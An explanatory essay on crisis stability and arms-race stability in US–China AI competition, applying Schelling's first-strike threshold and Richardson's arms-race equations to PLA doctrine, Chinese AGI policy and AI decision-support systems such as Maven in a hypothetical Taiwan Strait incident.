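# Crisis stability and arms-race stability in US–China AI competition

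## Incentives to strike first and incentives to keep building

In strategic studies, a field that grew up around nuclear weapons, crisis stability means that neither side gains by attacking first during a confrontation. Arms-race stability means that neither side's peacetime investment drives the other into an open-ended spiral of spending. American strategists developed both ideas with the Soviet Union in mind, and analysts now apply them to the competition between the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI). Because a crisis lasts days or weeks and an arms race lasts years, a measure that calms one may not affect the other, or may make it worse.

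### When fear alone makes attack pay

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the crisis problem its standard form in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, and then in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980). In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. The burglar would prefer to leave, and the householder would prefer to let him. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or thinks the other thinks he is about to, and so on. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It can arise even when neither side wants to fight, provided that shooting first is safer than waiting.

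Schelling and Morton Halperin based a programme for arms control on this idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). The political scientist Robert Jervis quotes their view that the advantage of starting a war was "the most mischievous character of today's strategic weapons" in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991). They concluded that enemies share an interest in the design of each other's forces, a view that was difficult to express in Washington at the time.

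A short calculation shows how much fear it takes. Let W be the value a government puts on continued peace, S the value of striking first, R the value of absorbing the rival's first strike, and p the chance, as the government sees it, that the rival will strike. Waiting brings W if the rival holds back and R if it does not, so waiting is worth (1 − p)W + pR on average. Striking is worth S. Striking therefore pays when S > (1 − p)W + pR, which rearranges to

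p > (W − S) / (W − R)

The right-hand side is the first-strike threshold. The units are arbitrary, so peace can stand at zero and the worst outcome at −100.

| Situation | W | S | R | First-strike advantage (S − R) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking first helps a little | 0 | −80 | −100 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Striking first helps a lot | 0 | −30 | −100 | 70 | 0.30 |
| Forces survive an attack | 0 | −80 | −85 | 5 | 0.94 |

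In the top row, a government has to think an enemy attack is 80 per cent likely before it does better by striking first. In the middle row the threshold is 30 per cent, and a few days of ambiguous warnings might be enough to reach it. The bottom row has the same value for striking first as the top row, but the state's forces can now survive an attack and retaliate, so waiting is less dangerous and the threshold rises to 94 per cent. War is a catastrophe in all three rows, but the threshold changes with the gap between S and R.

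Schelling's own version assigns 1 to peace, h to a successful surprise attack, −h to suffering one, and 0 to simultaneous attack. Attacking is then the better choice once the rival's chance of attacking exceeds 1 − h. His more general rule is to attack when the odds of an enemy strike exceed the loss from attacking in error divided by the loss from failing to attack in error. The threshold above is that rule applied to a state that expects the same result from striking whether or not the enemy was about to move. In the top row the two losses are 80 and 20, so the threshold is odds of four to one, or a probability of 0.8.

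Schelling unexpectedly found that fear does not compound between two sides that calculate calmly and both know the basic risks. They either both hold back or both attack immediately, with no intermediate outcome. Suppose h is 0.5 and each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally or by accident. Holding back is then worth 0.64 to each side and attacking a restrained rival is worth 0.4. Both hold back, and both know this, so the spiral of "he thinks I think" never starts. If the chance rises to 80 per cent, the values become 0.04 and 0.1, and both attack.

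Governments with imperfect warning systems can compound each other's fear. A warning system can miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and on a fixed budget, reducing one error increases the other. A worried government will sensibly demand less evidence before it treats a signal as an attack, which raises the chance that it launches by mistake. Its rival sees the change, worries more, and lowers its own threshold in turn. Depending on the numbers, this process either settles down or keeps escalating. Schelling concluded that a rich state might therefore do well to pay for improvements to its enemy's alert system.

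The threshold formula is useful mainly because it is so simple, but it has serious omissions. It treats p as a given, although p depends on what the rival believes about one's own plans. It assumes one decision-maker, although Schelling himself stressed that a decision in a crisis may depend on who is in the room and who holds delegated authority. It also assumes that the payoffs are known. Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, argues that states perceive an advantage in attacking more often than they have one, and that the perceived advantage has larger effects than the real one.

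Jervis made a more basic objection in 1991. He wrote that states start wars for political ends, and that it is hard to find a single war that both sides would have called off the moment it began. He also thought that analysts focused on the gap between S and R and forgot W. A government content with its prospects may hold back even in a dangerous crisis, while one that expects decline may attack even if striking first brings only a slight advantage. These are good arguments against treating first-strike advantage as the main cause of war in general, but they are weaker for nuclear war, as Jervis acknowledged. Nuclear war is so destructive that it is hard to see why anyone would start one without believing it inevitable and preferring to go first.

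Crisis stability does not guarantee peace. If both sides are sure that a nuclear exchange will not happen, either may feel freer to start a smaller fight, which strategists call the stability–instability paradox. Jervis thought the paradox was real but overstated, because nobody can be certain that a small fight will stay small.

### The security dilemma and the cost of keeping up

The racing question starts from the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) used this existing term to describe how many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain before 1914 needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid Germany's coast and seize its colonies and trade, whatever the British intended. Governments that do not understand the dilemma tend to think money is the only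 drawback of arming, so they arm more than they otherwise would.

The severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, which Jervis divided into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. The answer mainly affects arms races. The second is whether, with the forces each side has today, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow. This affects what he called short-run stability, which is another name for crisis stability. The two kinds of advantage often occur together, but they don't have to.

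His reasoning about budgets implies that if defence is cheap, a state can answer its rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival's next response is smaller again, and the build-ups eventually stop. If each response has to be larger than the one before, the build-ups keep growing.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist better known for his work on weather, had put this into mathematics decades earlier, after serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equations as follows, where x and y are the arms of two countries and t is time:

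dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Each line describes how fast one country's arms are growing. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients a and b measure what Richardson called fatigue, the drag that a country's existing arms exert on further growth because they cost money. Richardson called the constants g and h grievances, but Diehl (2020) points out in *What Richardson Got Right (and Wrong) About Arms Races and War* that they include every motive for arming that does not depend on the opponent's spending.

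The race is stable when ab exceeds kl. Suppose the first country adds one unit of arms and keeps it. The second country eventually settles l/b units higher, which gives the first reason to add k/a times that amount. One full round of reaction therefore turns one unit into kl/(ab) units. If that fraction is below one, each round is smaller than the last and the two countries eventually stop building, but if it is above one, the rounds grow and the buildup never settles.

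If a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 10, then ab (1) exceeds kl (0.25), so the race is stable. Setting growth to zero with x = y gives 0.5x − x + 10 = 0, so each country's spending settles at 20. If each country then acquires stronger motives of its own, raising g and h to 30, but reacts to the other's arms as before, spending settles at 60. Spending has tripled, but the race is just as stable because the stability condition doesn't include g or h.

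An outside observer would find it hard to tell a build-up that will level off from one that will keep accelerating. For example, both countries could start at 20, with one unit of time equal to a year. If g and h jump to 30 and the reaction coefficients stay at 0.5, each country reaches about 36 after one year, 51 after three and just under 60 after ten. If g and h stay at 10 and the reaction coefficients jump to 1.2, kl is 1.44 and the race is unstable. Each country then reaches about 36 after one year, 78 after three and about 467 after ten. An observer who sees a year of very fast growth therefore learns almost nothing about which case is under way. Diehl notes that Richardson looked at acceleration, because in a dangerous race the rate of increase is itself rising. Later researchers have mostly measured the speed of the build-up and ignored whether it was picking up or slowing down.

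Richardson tested the equations on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took its exponential growth as support. Smith explains that this is weak evidence, because exponential growth can also come from processes inside each country, such as pressure from a military industry, or from both countries reacting to a third. Surveys of later statistical work find little sign of stable equations of this kind in real spending data. Spending by India and Pakistan between 1962 and 1997 fitted such equations better than most, until the relation broke down at about the time both countries tested nuclear weapons. Richardson never claimed to be describing careful policy, and wrote that his equations show "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

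The model is a poor forecasting tool, but it is useful because it separates k and l from g and h. This lets us replace a vague worry about "racing" with a question we can answer, at least in principle, about how much of this spending would happen if the rival did not exist.

### How a race can cause an attack

Richardson's equations do not include a decision to go to war. Connecting arms races to war requires distinguishing preemptive attacks from preventive ones. A state attacks preemptively because it thinks its enemy is about to attack, within hours or days. Schelling's burglar story describes this kind of attack, and the threshold formula fits it directly. A state attacks preventively because it expects the balance of power to worsen over months or years, even though the enemy may have no plan to strike. Bismarck, the Prussian statesman, once compared preventive war to "committing suicide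 from fear of death", though Jervis also quotes him saying that no government that thought war inevitable would leave the timing to its enemy.

A preemptive motive comes from a high p and a preventive one from a low W. If peace means watching a rival pull steadily ahead, W falls and so does the threshold for attack. Once W is below S, attack is the better choice even when p is zero. A rival's perceived lead in AI is the obvious modern candidate for lowering W. The two kinds of stability are connected here because a peacetime race can create the expectation of decline that makes an attack look worthwhile. Jervis complained that the classic writers on arms control concentrated on preemption and said less about preventive war. More recent writing addresses both. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* defines strategic stability, a broader term, by the absence of pressure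 for preventive as well as preemptive strikes.

A model by the political scientist James Fearon analyses arms racing and the decision to attack together. Two equal states arm year by year, and either can attempt a "break out", a sudden burst of building meant to win a decisive edge. In equilibrium, they may reach a stable balance by building to the lowest level of arms at which a one-period burst no longer makes attack worthwhile. Otherwise they fight at the outset, because both expect that building to that level would cost more than it is worth. Peace is more likely when technology favours defence and when neither state much wants the other's territory. Between unequal states, either war or peace can follow.

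The historical record does not settle how often arms races cause wars. According to Diehl, a famous 1979 study by Michael Wallace found that they very often did, but critics showed that the study was severely flawed. Researchers now broadly agree that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but still argue over whether they cause wars or are a symptom of the hostility that does.

### Four combinations

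Since a race and a crisis can each be stable or unstable, there are four cases. None of the historical examples fits perfectly.

| | Crisis stable | Crisis unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Race stable** | American and Japanese navies after 1922 | India and Pakistan in 1971 |
| **Race unstable** | American and Soviet missiles from the late 1960s | Europe in 1914 |

Europe in 1914 is the standard case of both crisis stability and arms-race stability failing. The powers had been raising their military budgets in response to one another. Their general staffs also believed that whichever army moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and win quickly, and each knew that the other believed it. The fighting soon showed that they were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Jervis argued in 1978 that if the governments had understood their own weapons, they would have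 rushed to their own trenches instead of attacking. But the same powers had come through several earlier crises without war, which the theory cannot easily explain, and historians still dispute Germany's motives. At sea, nobody felt the same pressure to strike first, because mines, submarines and coastal guns protected fleets in harbour.

The Washington naval agreements of 1922 came close to removing both the incentive to strike first and the incentive to keep building. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the Pacific. Japan's fleet was too small to win far from home, and an American fleet would have had to cross an ocean without defended bases. A Japanese diplomat described the aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". The arrangement worked for as long as Japan accepted the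 status quo.

The US–Soviet nuclear arms race continued even while the incentive to strike first stayed low. That incentive was low partly because missile submarines gave each side a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences also left each side's cities exposed, so neither could hope to attack and then shelter from retaliation. Jervis thought this should have slowed the race too. One side's submarine missiles cannot target the other's submarines, so neither side has a military need to match the other's numbers. But both kept adding warheads through the 1970s, partly, he thought, because politicians saw the totals as a measure of power and will.

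Schelling had already shown that larger missile forces could make a first strike harder. Suppose a state needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the state has 200 missiles, the attacker must fire a little over 200. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. An advantage of two or three to one may be enough for a successful first strike when forces are small, but it may take ten to one when they are large. However, the kind of weapons built can matter more than the pace of building. Land-based missiles with several separately targeted warheads undermine Schelling's reasoning because one missile can destroy several others on the ground. Jervis warned that relying on them could bring back the dangers of the 1950s, when bombers stood exposed on their airfields.

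People most easily overlook the remaining combination, a steady arms race with a dangerous crisis. India and Pakistan fit it loosely. Their spending roughly followed a regular Richardson pattern in those decades, and neither suddenly pulled ahead. But aircraft on the ground were a tempting target, and in December 1971, when a wider war was already looming, Pakistan opened it with air strikes on Indian airfields.

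A more recent model gives another reason not to expect the two dangers to rise together. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. A strong advantage for defence is best for both. The worst case is an intermediate balance between attack and defence, where states must arm heavily to deter attack and any war is large. When attack has a great advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller and shorter.

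### Why AI fits these models awkwardly

Schelling and Richardson both had in mind weapons such as missiles and warships, which, unlike AI, could be counted, belonged to governments and had few other uses.

AI is general-purpose, so a system that plans deliveries can also plan military logistics. Analysts can estimate roughly how many missiles would survive a missile attack, but they have no comparable way to calculate what a "first strike" with or against an AI system would achieve. In the near term, AI probably affects crises mostly indirectly, by changing S and R for other weapons or by changing p through faster or less reliable warnings. The overlap between civilian and military uses also makes agreements harder. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, place AI in an arms-control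 "dead zone" because its civilian and military forms are so alike and so entangled that inspecting one would expose a state's economic and military secrets. Jervis's hopes for a way out of the security dilemma depended on distinguishing defensive weapons from offensive ones, but an inspector would struggle to tell whether an AI system was a weapon.

Private companies build most AI infrastructure, whereas Richardson's x and y are the arms levels of states. His fatigue terms, a and b, reflect arms that only cost money, but a data centre can earn it. If AI investment pays for some of its own growth, a and b are smaller than they would be for warships, and a given level of reaction to the rival brings the race nearer to instability. Companies also spend to win customers and beat domestic competitors, and that spending belongs in g and h, the terms that don't depend on the rival's arms. Whether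 AI spending is an arms race depends on how much of it is a reaction to the rival country and how much is commercial. Smith mentions a further difficulty, which Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator raised in 1999. Richardson's equations implicitly assume constant or declining returns, and a technology in which each gain makes the next one easier can have several equilibria instead of one. AI that speeds up AI research looks like such a technology.

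AI capability is hard to measure. Chips and spending are inputs, and two countries may turn the same inputs into very different capabilities. What counts as AI also changes, since people tend to stop calling a thing AI once computers can do it. Schelling saw a smaller version of this problem in 1960. Two enemies would find it hard to enforce an agreement on how easily their warning systems could be triggered, because the setting lay partly in rules for future decisions and not in equipment that an inspector could look at. Nearly everything of interest in software is hard to inspect for the same reason.

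Governments must then act on guesses about p and W that they have few ways to check. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, argues that stability will depend on what leaders believe AI can do, regardless of what it can actually do. A nuclear-armed government that fears its rival is about to disarm it with an AI-enabled strike could attack first, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

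## Chinese military thought on escalation, stability and AI

Schelling and Jervis thought crisis stability depended mainly on whether each side's forces could survive an attack. Chinese military writers put more weight on leaders, who in their account keep a conflict limited by planning for it, tying the fighting to a political aim and holding the initiative.

The main source for this account is *Science of Military Strategy*, a series of textbooks from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute, produced the 2001 and 2013 editions. The National Defense University, where senior officers study, issued its own version in 2015 and revised it in 2017 and 2020.

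The PLA keeps its binding rules for joint operations secret, so outsiders study these teaching texts, which are close to doctrine but not doctrine themselves. China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* describes the 2020 edition as a core text for senior officers. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Unmasking the Devil in the Details* cautions that the series is "not a bible of Chinese strategic thinking" and that its influence on PLA leaders is almost impossible to gauge. Party congress reports and government white papers carry more authority but give less detail. Articles by individual officers and professors carry much less authority, though foreign analysts sometimes quote them as if the high command had approved them.

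### War control

In the 2001 edition, war control means deliberate action by leaders to limit a war's outbreak, scale, intensity and consequences. In *War Control* (2006), Lonnie Henley, a former American intelligence officer, traced the idea through several PLA texts and found that it covers peacetime arms control, crisis management and the control of fighting once it has begun. Planners choose a limited aim, then targets and weapons to fit it. During the war they raise or lower the pressure and look for a good moment to stop.

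Control in this sense depends on keeping the initiative. PLA writers expect that a side that only reacts will lose control of the war's pace and scale, so they favour early strikes on the enemy's command networks, sensors and bases. China's official strategy of "active defence" commits it to strike only after an enemy has struck, but the 2001 textbook allows a challenge to a country's sovereignty to count as the first shot politically, even if nobody has fired a weapon. The PLA could therefore start the fighting and still describe its action as a response.

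The prospect of an early Chinese attack on American networks worries people who study crisis stability, because such an attack is attractive only when striking first brings a large advantage. American planners have considered similar attacks on Chinese networks, so both sides face pressure to strike first. A Chinese commander may see moving forces early to show resolve as a way to control the crisis, but it would raise Washington's estimate of the chance that China is about to attack.

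In a related criticism, Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND argued in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) that Chinese authors wrote a lot about deliberate escalation but very little about inadvertent escalation, in which a state takes a step it considers acceptable and crosses a line that matters to its enemy. For example, the PLA might jam a satellite to slow an American fleet, without intending to escalate. If the same satellite also warns of nuclear attack, Washington may think the escalation was deliberate.

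Drawing on Chinese-language sources and interviews, Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel found in *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019) that Chinese strategists doubt anyone could keep a nuclear war limited, and that China's nuclear doctrine contains no clear plans for limited nuclear use. But the same strategists were confident that a conventional war with the United States would not become nuclear, which could keep them from noticing the danger. American experts tend to worry more about a conventional war becoming nuclear, and to be more confident that a nuclear war could be limited. A war could therefore come close to nuclear use because China underestimated the risk, then become nuclear because the United States expected to keep it limited.

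The fullest Chinese reply is *Assessing China–U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* (2022) by Wu Riqiang, an arms-control scholar. Wu accepted that a conventional war could escalate by accident but judged the risk extremely low. American conventional attacks might unintentionally hit some Chinese nuclear forces, but enough would survive that Beijing would not have to use them or lose them. Chinese leaders would probably keep a minimum of emergency communication with those forces, and command is highly centralised and gives priority to preventing an unauthorised launch. Wu's case is strong on capability but less complete on perception, because leaders under attack would have to work out quickly, with damaged communications, that the losses were unintentional.

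China's 2015 white paper on military strategy also addresses inadvertent escalation, telling the armed forces to control major crises and properly handle possible "chain reactions". In a 2016 study, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston found that Chinese crisis specialists had adopted many familiar rules of restraint, such as limiting one's aims and keeping channels open, but that these rules conflict with a military doctrine of seizing the initiative early. The criticism that China neglects inadvertent escalation therefore applies more to the PLA's operational writing than to Chinese scholarship as a whole.

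### A broader meaning of strategic stability

Chinese arms-control scholars know the American vocabulary well. Li Bin, a physicist at Tsinghua University, uses the terms "crisis stability" and "arms-race stability" in much the same sense as Schelling's successors do. Chinese officials, however, use "strategic stability" in a broader sense.

In a joint statement in June 2016, China and Russia objected to treating strategic stability as a purely military question about nuclear weapons. They wanted the term to include political conditions: respect for the United Nations Charter, non-interference in other countries' affairs, and regard for each state's legitimate interests. They also asked states to keep their military forces at the lowest level that national security requires, and criticised American missile defences. The two governments returned to the subject in May 2025 and strongly criticised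 the new American plan for a national missile shield.

In official Chinese usage, strategic stability describes the relationship between two governments as well as their arsenals, so governments that detest each other can't have it. The American sense of the term allows for such hostility, and the United States and the Soviet Union had strategic stability in that sense for long periods. By the Chinese definition, arms sales to Taiwan can damage strategic stability even if they don't change any calculation about a nuclear first strike. Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in 2024 that Beijing's nuclear build-up also had a political purpose, because its leaders hoped a larger arsenal would make Washington accept China's rise. This is Zhao's inference, and no official text confirms it.

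The broad definition places most of the blame on the country with more alliances and bases abroad, and it offers China no clear test of whether its own build-up is destabilising. This is a weakness, but it also makes the definition convenient for China. Chinese academics do not always follow it. Qi Haotian, who teaches international relations at Peking University, uses the phrase mostly in its nuclear sense in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications* (Qi, 2026). In terms that an American textbook could use, Qi warns that AI-assisted reconnaissance could tempt the stronger side to attack the other's nuclear forces and put the weaker side under pressure to use them first.

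### Intelligentized warfare

PLA theorists divide modern war into three stages. Mechanised war depended on engines and firepower, and informatised war on sensors and networks. In the third stage, intelligentised war, AI shapes sensing, command and weapons. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, traced much of the early enthusiasm for AI to 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. PLA strategists took the result as evidence that machines could compete with people at planning and judgement.

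The idea entered official policy in October 2017, when President Xi Jinping called for faster military "intelligentization" at the Communist Party congress. The 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". The 2022 party congress told the PLA to study informatised and intelligentized warfare together, and in October 2025 the party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for combining mechanisation, informatisation and intelligentization. These documents make intelligentization an investment priority, but they do not specify when a machine may decide to fire.

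Many PLA authors define "intelligentized warfare" as the use of intelligent weapons, and tactics suited to them, through a shared information network. This warfare takes place on land, at sea, in the air and in space, across the electromagnetic spectrum and computer networks, and in the "cognitive domain", meaning the enemy's perceptions and decisions.

How firmly the PLA has adopted these ideas is debatable. In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) reads the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* as a decisive turn that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. China Brief's comparison of the editions supports part of that reading, since it found new material on intelligentization in the 2020 text. But the text is a university textbook, which can't commit the whole force to a doctrine, and describing future conflict is different from planning for the next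 war. In 2020, defence ministry spokesman Ren Guoqiang also conceded that the PLA was still a long way from robust capabilities even for informatised war. Mayer's reading is a Western inference, and it is more convincing as an account of what the PLA wants than of what it is ready to do.

AI's main attraction is speed. Chinese and American officers both expect it to shorten the cycle in which a force observes, interprets, decides and acts. Chinese theorists expect algorithms to combine data from many sources, predict the enemy's intentions and match weapons to targets. These hopes led to the PLA's work on decision-support software, which proposes options and leaves the decision to a human. Some authors go further and imagine combat systems that learn and repair themselves. The PLA author Chen Hanghui wrote of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which human thinking can no longer keep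 up with the pace of combat.

Intelligentized warfare is in tension with war control, which assumes that leaders have time to judge the effect of one attack before ordering the next. If machines act faster than a headquarters can follow, leaders keep their formal authority but have no time to use it. The Communist Party also insists on firm political command of the army, which gives the PLA its own reason to dislike autonomous systems. A long tradition in Chinese military thought, reinforced by Marxism, holds that people rather than weapons decide wars. Many PLA writers therefore describe AI as an aid to commanders.

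Qi writes that, at the theatre level of war, a high-speed battlefield could exceed the control of human commanders or "seduce" them, so that an isolated incident rapidly becomes a confrontation neither side can contain. Opaque algorithms or bad data could mislead a government about what its rival is doing, as could deepfakes or a cyberattack in a tense moment. Qi also doubts that keeping humans in control of nuclear launch solves the problem. AI enters at many points in the chain of people and machines that produces a decision, so a human can make the final choice and still rely on machine errors that nobody noticed.

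This is inadvertent escalation, the subject that the RAND researchers found missing in 2008. Qi is a civilian academic, and his essay appeared on a bilingual website with many foreign readers, so it is poor evidence of what PLA commanders believe. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick's review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, provides better evidence. In those articles, Chinese defence experts writing for one another complained about poor data, weak sensors and networks, and AI systems that they could not fully trust. Their complaints are mostly about whether the technology will work, but a commander who distrusts a system's advice also has some reason to slow down, which may be useful in a crisis.

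### Fear of an arms race

China officially says it does not seek an AI arms race. Its December 2021 position paper on military AI asked all countries, especially major powers, to act prudently and refrain from seeking absolute military advantage. Beijing has repeated the message at the United Nations and elsewhere. The wording also fits its interests, because the United States is most often accused of seeking absolute advantage.

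Qi reports this position but explains why it may not help much. He notes that American military leaders have also signaled restraint, but neither country is willing to look weak, and each fears falling behind. When one fields a new system, the other feels pressured and often devotes "equivalent or greater resources" to catching up. The two countries could "win the race but lose security".

In Richardson's terms, Qi describes reaction coefficients that could be high enough to make the race unstable. Qi argues that this is worse than an ordinary security dilemma because each country wants more than to protect what it has and hopes AI will change the balance in its favour. That motive belongs in the grievance term of Richardson's model, whereas a promise not to race addresses only the reaction term.

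Qi offers no figures, and they would be hard to find. The Pentagon's unclassified AI budget rose from $600 million in fiscal 2016 to $2.5 billion in fiscal 2021, but China publishes no comparable series, so nobody can estimate from public budgets how strongly either military reacts to the other's spending. Qi's account is an informed opinion about motives. It is valuable mainly because a Chinese scholar writing in China does not exempt his own government.

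### How far Beijing is pursuing AGI

Much American discussion of a race assumes that both countries are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Specialists disagree about whether the Chinese government is. Jacob Stokes considers four ways of interpreting China's behaviour in *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington. He concludes that no single interpretation is enough and that China's approach is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

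Other specialists take firmer positions on whether China is pursuing AGI. China Brief (2025) argues that AGI has become part of China's modernisation programme, with state institutions, elite laboratories and companies mobilised together. Its evidence includes the "AI+" plan of August 2025, which set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. But Chan (2026) testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI, although some Chinese companies say they are. The AI+ milestones favour Chan's reading because they mostly concern how widely people and firms use AI. They include targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of intelligent devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, which a government could meet without building anything close to AGI.

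Part of the dispute is about words, because the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". A Chinese official who endorses it may have a versatile chatbot in mind. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, AGI in China looks like a bottom-up movement, driven by a shortage of computing power, that is slowly gaining influence among top policymakers. Chinese laboratories may already do work that Silicon Valley would consider a step towards AGI, but call it something else. If Beijing decides to race, ChinaTalk expects it to aim for a different kind of system from the one American laboratories have in mind. One candidate is embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world, for example through robots. *China's Embodied AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, reports that China backs this approach partly as another path to AGI.

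Counting Chinese frontier models would miss that path, and searching Chinese policy papers for the word "AGI" could miss it too. CNAS recommends that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Participating officials would first have to agree on what a Chinese attempt looks like, but a large investment in factory robots could be an industrial policy, a route to AGI or both.

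## AI decision support in a Taiwan Strait or South China Sea crisis

The US and Chinese militaries are both buying decision-support software that could cut hours of staff work to minutes in a crisis near Taiwan. Even without AGI, this could shorten the time between spotting a ship and attacking it. Political leaders would still control how long they took to decide.

### From sensor data to a list of options

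The main American AI decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington research organisation CSIS, explains how an operator uses it.

The software takes in data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents. The version at the American headquarters for the Middle East drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. When the operator selects a target, the software ranks the available weapons by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The operator orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Language models, added later, answer questions in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of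 detections and help draft courses of action.

Much of the time saved comes from the first step. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

In exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This probably overstates the software's benefit, because it compares an exercise with a war. Maven has since been used in a war. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer as saying that it helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures measure speed and volume, and are little guide to how often the software was wrong. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven correctly identified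 a tank about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. CSIS believes that its performance has improved dramatically since then.

Maven is now standard equipment, with users rising from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that it is in every American regional command. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the Pentagon ordered that Maven become a permanent budget programme by the end of September. There is less experience with it in the Pacific, where its large-scale debut is planned for a US–Japanese command exercise in late 2026, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance.

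### What the PLA has

Outsiders cannot describe any PLA system in similar detail, so the best evidence is what the PLA has tried to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from 2023 and 2024. One was for software to match intelligence from many sources automatically by target location. Another was for simultaneous control of more than 80 aircraft over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for systems that would read news and social media and predict how political events would develop. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The requests do not show which systems worked or entered service.

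Chinese claims about speed are harder to assess. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports that software made decisions 43 per cent faster than experienced commanders in simulated amphibious assaults. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) says the PLA has reportedly deployed the system with battalions, but a simulation is weak evidence of deployment. The gain in speed is also modest, since a decision that takes commanders ten minutes would still take the software six or seven.

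Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in a summary, reported by Reuters and carried by The Jerusalem Post, that a system using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The comparison is also odd because it gives the human team only 17 seconds per scenario, and human planners do not work that way. The PLA more plausibly uses such models to read and sort information. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that the PLA had very likely adopted DeepSeek's models by early 2025 and was probably using them for intelligence work.

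The PLA insists that these systems only advise. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the PLA's official newspaper for articles that gave human commanders the final say over AI, and found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. These counts measure what the PLA publishes, which may differ from what its officers do. But Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports that Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads a PLA engineering university, argued in a leading Chinese defence journal that AI should automate decisions in real time.

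### A drone hits a destroyer

Suppose that during a large Chinese exercise around Taiwan, a Chinese surveillance drone flies into an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait and kills two sailors. The Americans don't know whether the collision was an accident or an attack. The drone's operators have lost their video link and don't know whether the Americans shot it down.

Maven hardly matters in the first few minutes, when the destroyer's captain has to decide whether more drones are coming and relies on the ship's own radar and weapons.

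By half past two, the regional headquarters has a map of every Chinese ship and missile launcher that American sensors can find, with a ranked list of ways to attack them. Without AI decision support, the staff might have needed until evening. If the PLA has the systems it asked for, a Chinese headquarters has a similar map of American ships. In that case, both staffs have options for attack before anyone knows why the drone crashed.

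The estimates in this table are illustrative, apart from the 72-hour planning cycle.

| Task | Older staff work | With decision support | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine radar tracks, video and intercepts | Hours | Minutes | Access to the data |
| Find nearby ships and launchers | Hours | Minutes | Sensor coverage |
| Rank ways to attack them | Hours | Minutes | Human review |
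| Plan a full day of air operations | 72 hours | Up to 72 hours for now | Data held in separate units' files |
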